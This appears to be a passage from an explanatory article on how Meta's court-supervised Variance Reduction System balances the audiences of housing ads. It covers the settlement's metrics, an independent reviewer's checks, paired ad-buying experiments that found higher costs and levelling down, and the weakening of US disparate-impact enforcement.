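The sum runs over the groups. A group's delivered share is its share of the ad's impressions. Its eligible share is its share of the impressions that the ad's target audience received from all advertisers in the previous 30 days, so people who use Facebook more count for more. Despite its name, this measure is not the statistical variance.

Suppose the eligible audience is 20% black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% everyone else, but these groups receive 12%, 16%, 62% and 10% of the impressions. The variance is ½ × (8 + 4 + 12 + 0) = 12%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 12% of all impressions from white users to black and Hispanic users.

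The settlement doesn't require every ad to stay within a limit. It sets a minimum for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance is low enough. These are the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and the results Meta reported for May to August 2024:

| | Required coverage | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
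| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Users state their own sex, but Meta estimates race from surnames and addresses. The targets for race are less strict and allow almost one in five of the larger ads to exceed 10%.

### What the official reviewer could verify

The Justice Department announced that Meta would have to provide any information needed to verify compliance, and that a court would settle disputes about access. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the reviewer, the department agreed, and Meta paid for the work.

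Guidehouse recalculated all the coverage figures and got exactly the same results as Meta. This is weak evidence that the figures are right, because Guidehouse applied the same formula to totals that Meta supplied. If Meta had miscounted the impressions, both calculations would contain the same error.

Guidehouse had no records of individual users for the period, so it also created artificial data to test how Meta samples users, estimates race and adds up impressions. It found the sampling consistent with random selection. The coverage figures were sensitive to the rule for assigning people to a race and to the random noise that Meta adds for privacy, but Guidehouse considered Meta's choices reasonable. It also recalculated coverage as if every ad with a possible sampling or counting problem had failed. The largest drop, for estimated race among ads with at least 300 impressions, was from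 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%.

These checks are good evidence that Meta applied the formula as agreed. However, the reviewer ran no ads of its own and received no information on costs. The coverage targets also include no comparison with the audiences the same ads would have reached without the system.

### Testing the system by buying ads

Imana and colleagues made that comparison with paired testing, in which two versions of the same thing differ in only one respect. Earlier researchers had run different ads for the same audience to see which people Meta showed each ad to. Imana and colleagues instead ran two copies of the same ad, one with the Variance Reduction System and one without.

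Meta applies the system to any ad the advertiser labels as housing. Leaving the label off a real housing ad would break Meta's rules, so the researchers used non-housing ads and labelled one copy of each as housing. They chose ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product that were likely to reach a skewed audience.

They tested each of the six ads for race and for sex, using three audiences each time, for a total of 36 pairs of copies. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average. All 36 pairs therefore cost only about $1,440.

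The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and contained equal numbers of black and white men and women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it does report their region. The researchers therefore uploaded only black voters from some regions and only white voters from others, so that a person's region revealed their race.

In all 18 pairs that tested variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. With the system, it was below 5% in 15 of those pairs. The effect on variance by sex was smaller, because 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5% without the system. The system may therefore have contributed little to some of Meta's high coverage for sex.

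On average, the system also reduced the number of people who saw each ad by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. These are almost the same finding, since reaching 9.8% fewer people with the same $20 raises the cost per person by about 11%. The researchers give no margin of error for either average.

Only Meta knows the eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them from the average audience of the ads that had the system switched on. This is a possible weakness, because those ads were bound to look close to the target. A separate check supports the estimate, though. About 43% of the uploaded voters whom Meta matched to real accounts were black, and the researchers had estimated an eligible share of 42%.

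The two copies of each ad went to separate audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other, but other advertisers may have competed harder for one audience than the other. If the housing label affects delivery in other ways, some of the extra cost may also come from the label and not from the bid adjustments. The extra cost may be lower for ordinary housing ads with less skew to correct.

Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it had no legal target to meet. The researchers ran the hair-product ad under each possible labelling with three audiences. Black users received 60–65% of the impressions with no label, 55–60% with a job or credit label, and 43–44% with a housing label. This is only one ad, but it suggests the voluntary version is much weaker.

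### Levelling down

An organisation can close a gap between two groups by levelling down, which means making the better-off group worse off without helping the other, or making both worse off.

| | People reached in group A | People reached in group B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 600 | 400 | 10% |
| Levelling down | 390 | 390 | 0% |
| Redistribution | 500 | 500 | 0% |
| Levelling up | 600 | 600 | 0% |

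The last three results score equally well on the settlement's measure, though levelling down gives 220 fewer people a chance to see the ad.

Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the six pairs that used the hair-product ad. In four of them, the ad reached fewer people in both groups. In a fifth, it reached far fewer people in one group without a matching gain in the other. These results show that levelling down can happen while the measured disparity falls, but six small tests of one ad can't establish how common it is among housing ads.

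Complying with the settlement might not benefit users, because its measure uses shares, which can become equal while the totals fall. The measure also counts impressions rather than people. In the researchers' example, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman has a variance of zero. The researchers recommend counting the people reached.

Coverage is also a share of ads, so an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. The researchers used 2024 data on nearly 33,000 political ads to estimate how much this could matter. If the 19% of ads that are allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race were the largest ones, 79% of all impressions would be on ads without the protection. They present this as a gap in the settlement and have no evidence that Meta exploited it. Separate targets for small and large ads would close the gap.

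Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) describes the system as a way to advance the "equitable distribution" of ads. The system's stated goal was to make the audience that sees an ad more closely reflect the people eligible to see it, and Meta did not promise that more people would see the ads. Both the official review and the independent test support the claim that the system achieved this goal for housing ads.

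Even reach is a limited measure, since someone who sees an ad for a flat may not want the flat or get it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends asking users which ads for housing, jobs and credit they want to see, instead of relying on the platform to judge what is relevant to them.

### Dividing the budget instead

To find out whether the extra cost was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a simpler approach, splitting a $20 budget into separate $5 campaigns for black women, black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under Meta's system, again in 36 pairs. In the vast majority of comparisons, the four separate campaigns reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person.

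This is good evidence that Meta's system is not the cheapest way to reach a balanced audience. The comparison was with Meta's system, not an ordinary ad, so it doesn't show that dividing the budget costs nothing. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal audiences, since some groups cost more to reach.

Most advertisers couldn't divide their budgets by race themselves, because they don't know the race of their audience and the settlement barred Meta from letting them target housing ads by race. Meta could divide the budgets for them using its own estimates of users' race, but explicitly allocating money by race could raise the same legal problem as setting a different threshold for each group.

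### After court oversight

Court oversight of Meta was due to end on 27 June 2026. Meta's special rules for housing, job and finance ads remained online afterwards. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, found that Meta changed only two sentences on the rules page between 28 June and 1 August, and recorded only small changes in the 10 August version.

These rules mainly limit advertisers, for example by restricting targeting by age, sex and location. Meta applied the same restrictions to ads for financial products from January 2025. The Variance Reduction System works after the advertiser has chosen an audience, so the rules page doesn't show whether Meta still adjusts bids, or by how much. This is worth checking because the results were weaker for job and credit ads, for which the system never had to meet a legal target. Any researcher with an advertising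 account could repeat the paired tests for a small sum.

### Less legal pressure for reviews

Both companies agreed to a review under legal pressure. Meta was settling a federal lawsuit. Upstart had received letters from US senators and a demand letter from the two groups that later helped to appoint its monitor. Regulators were also pressing lenders to search for less discriminatory alternatives. Relman Colfax notes that in April 2023 the head of fair lending at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau called rigorous searches "a critical component" of compliance. In its final report, the firm also asked regulators to explain how lenders should decide whether an alternative is good enough.

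In April 2025, however, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it and to review pending cases, including those under the lending and housing laws. The bureau went further in its change to its lending rules, which took effect in July 2026 and rejected disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act altogether.

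Under that reading of the Act, a lender in Upstart's position has no duty to adopt a fairer model, whether that model is 15 points less accurate or equally accurate. But intentional discrimination remains illegal, so lenders still have a reason to check their models for proxies.

Housing is different because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Mortgage lenders and companies that deliver housing ads can therefore still face private lawsuits, even if the government brings fewer cases.

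Losing cooperative reviews would do more damage in lending than in advertising. Researchers can test an ad system by buying ads, but they can't learn a lender's error rates by sending it fictitious applications, because fictitious borrowers never repay or default. Only the lender and its partners have the repayment records, and they have less reason to share them without legal pressure.
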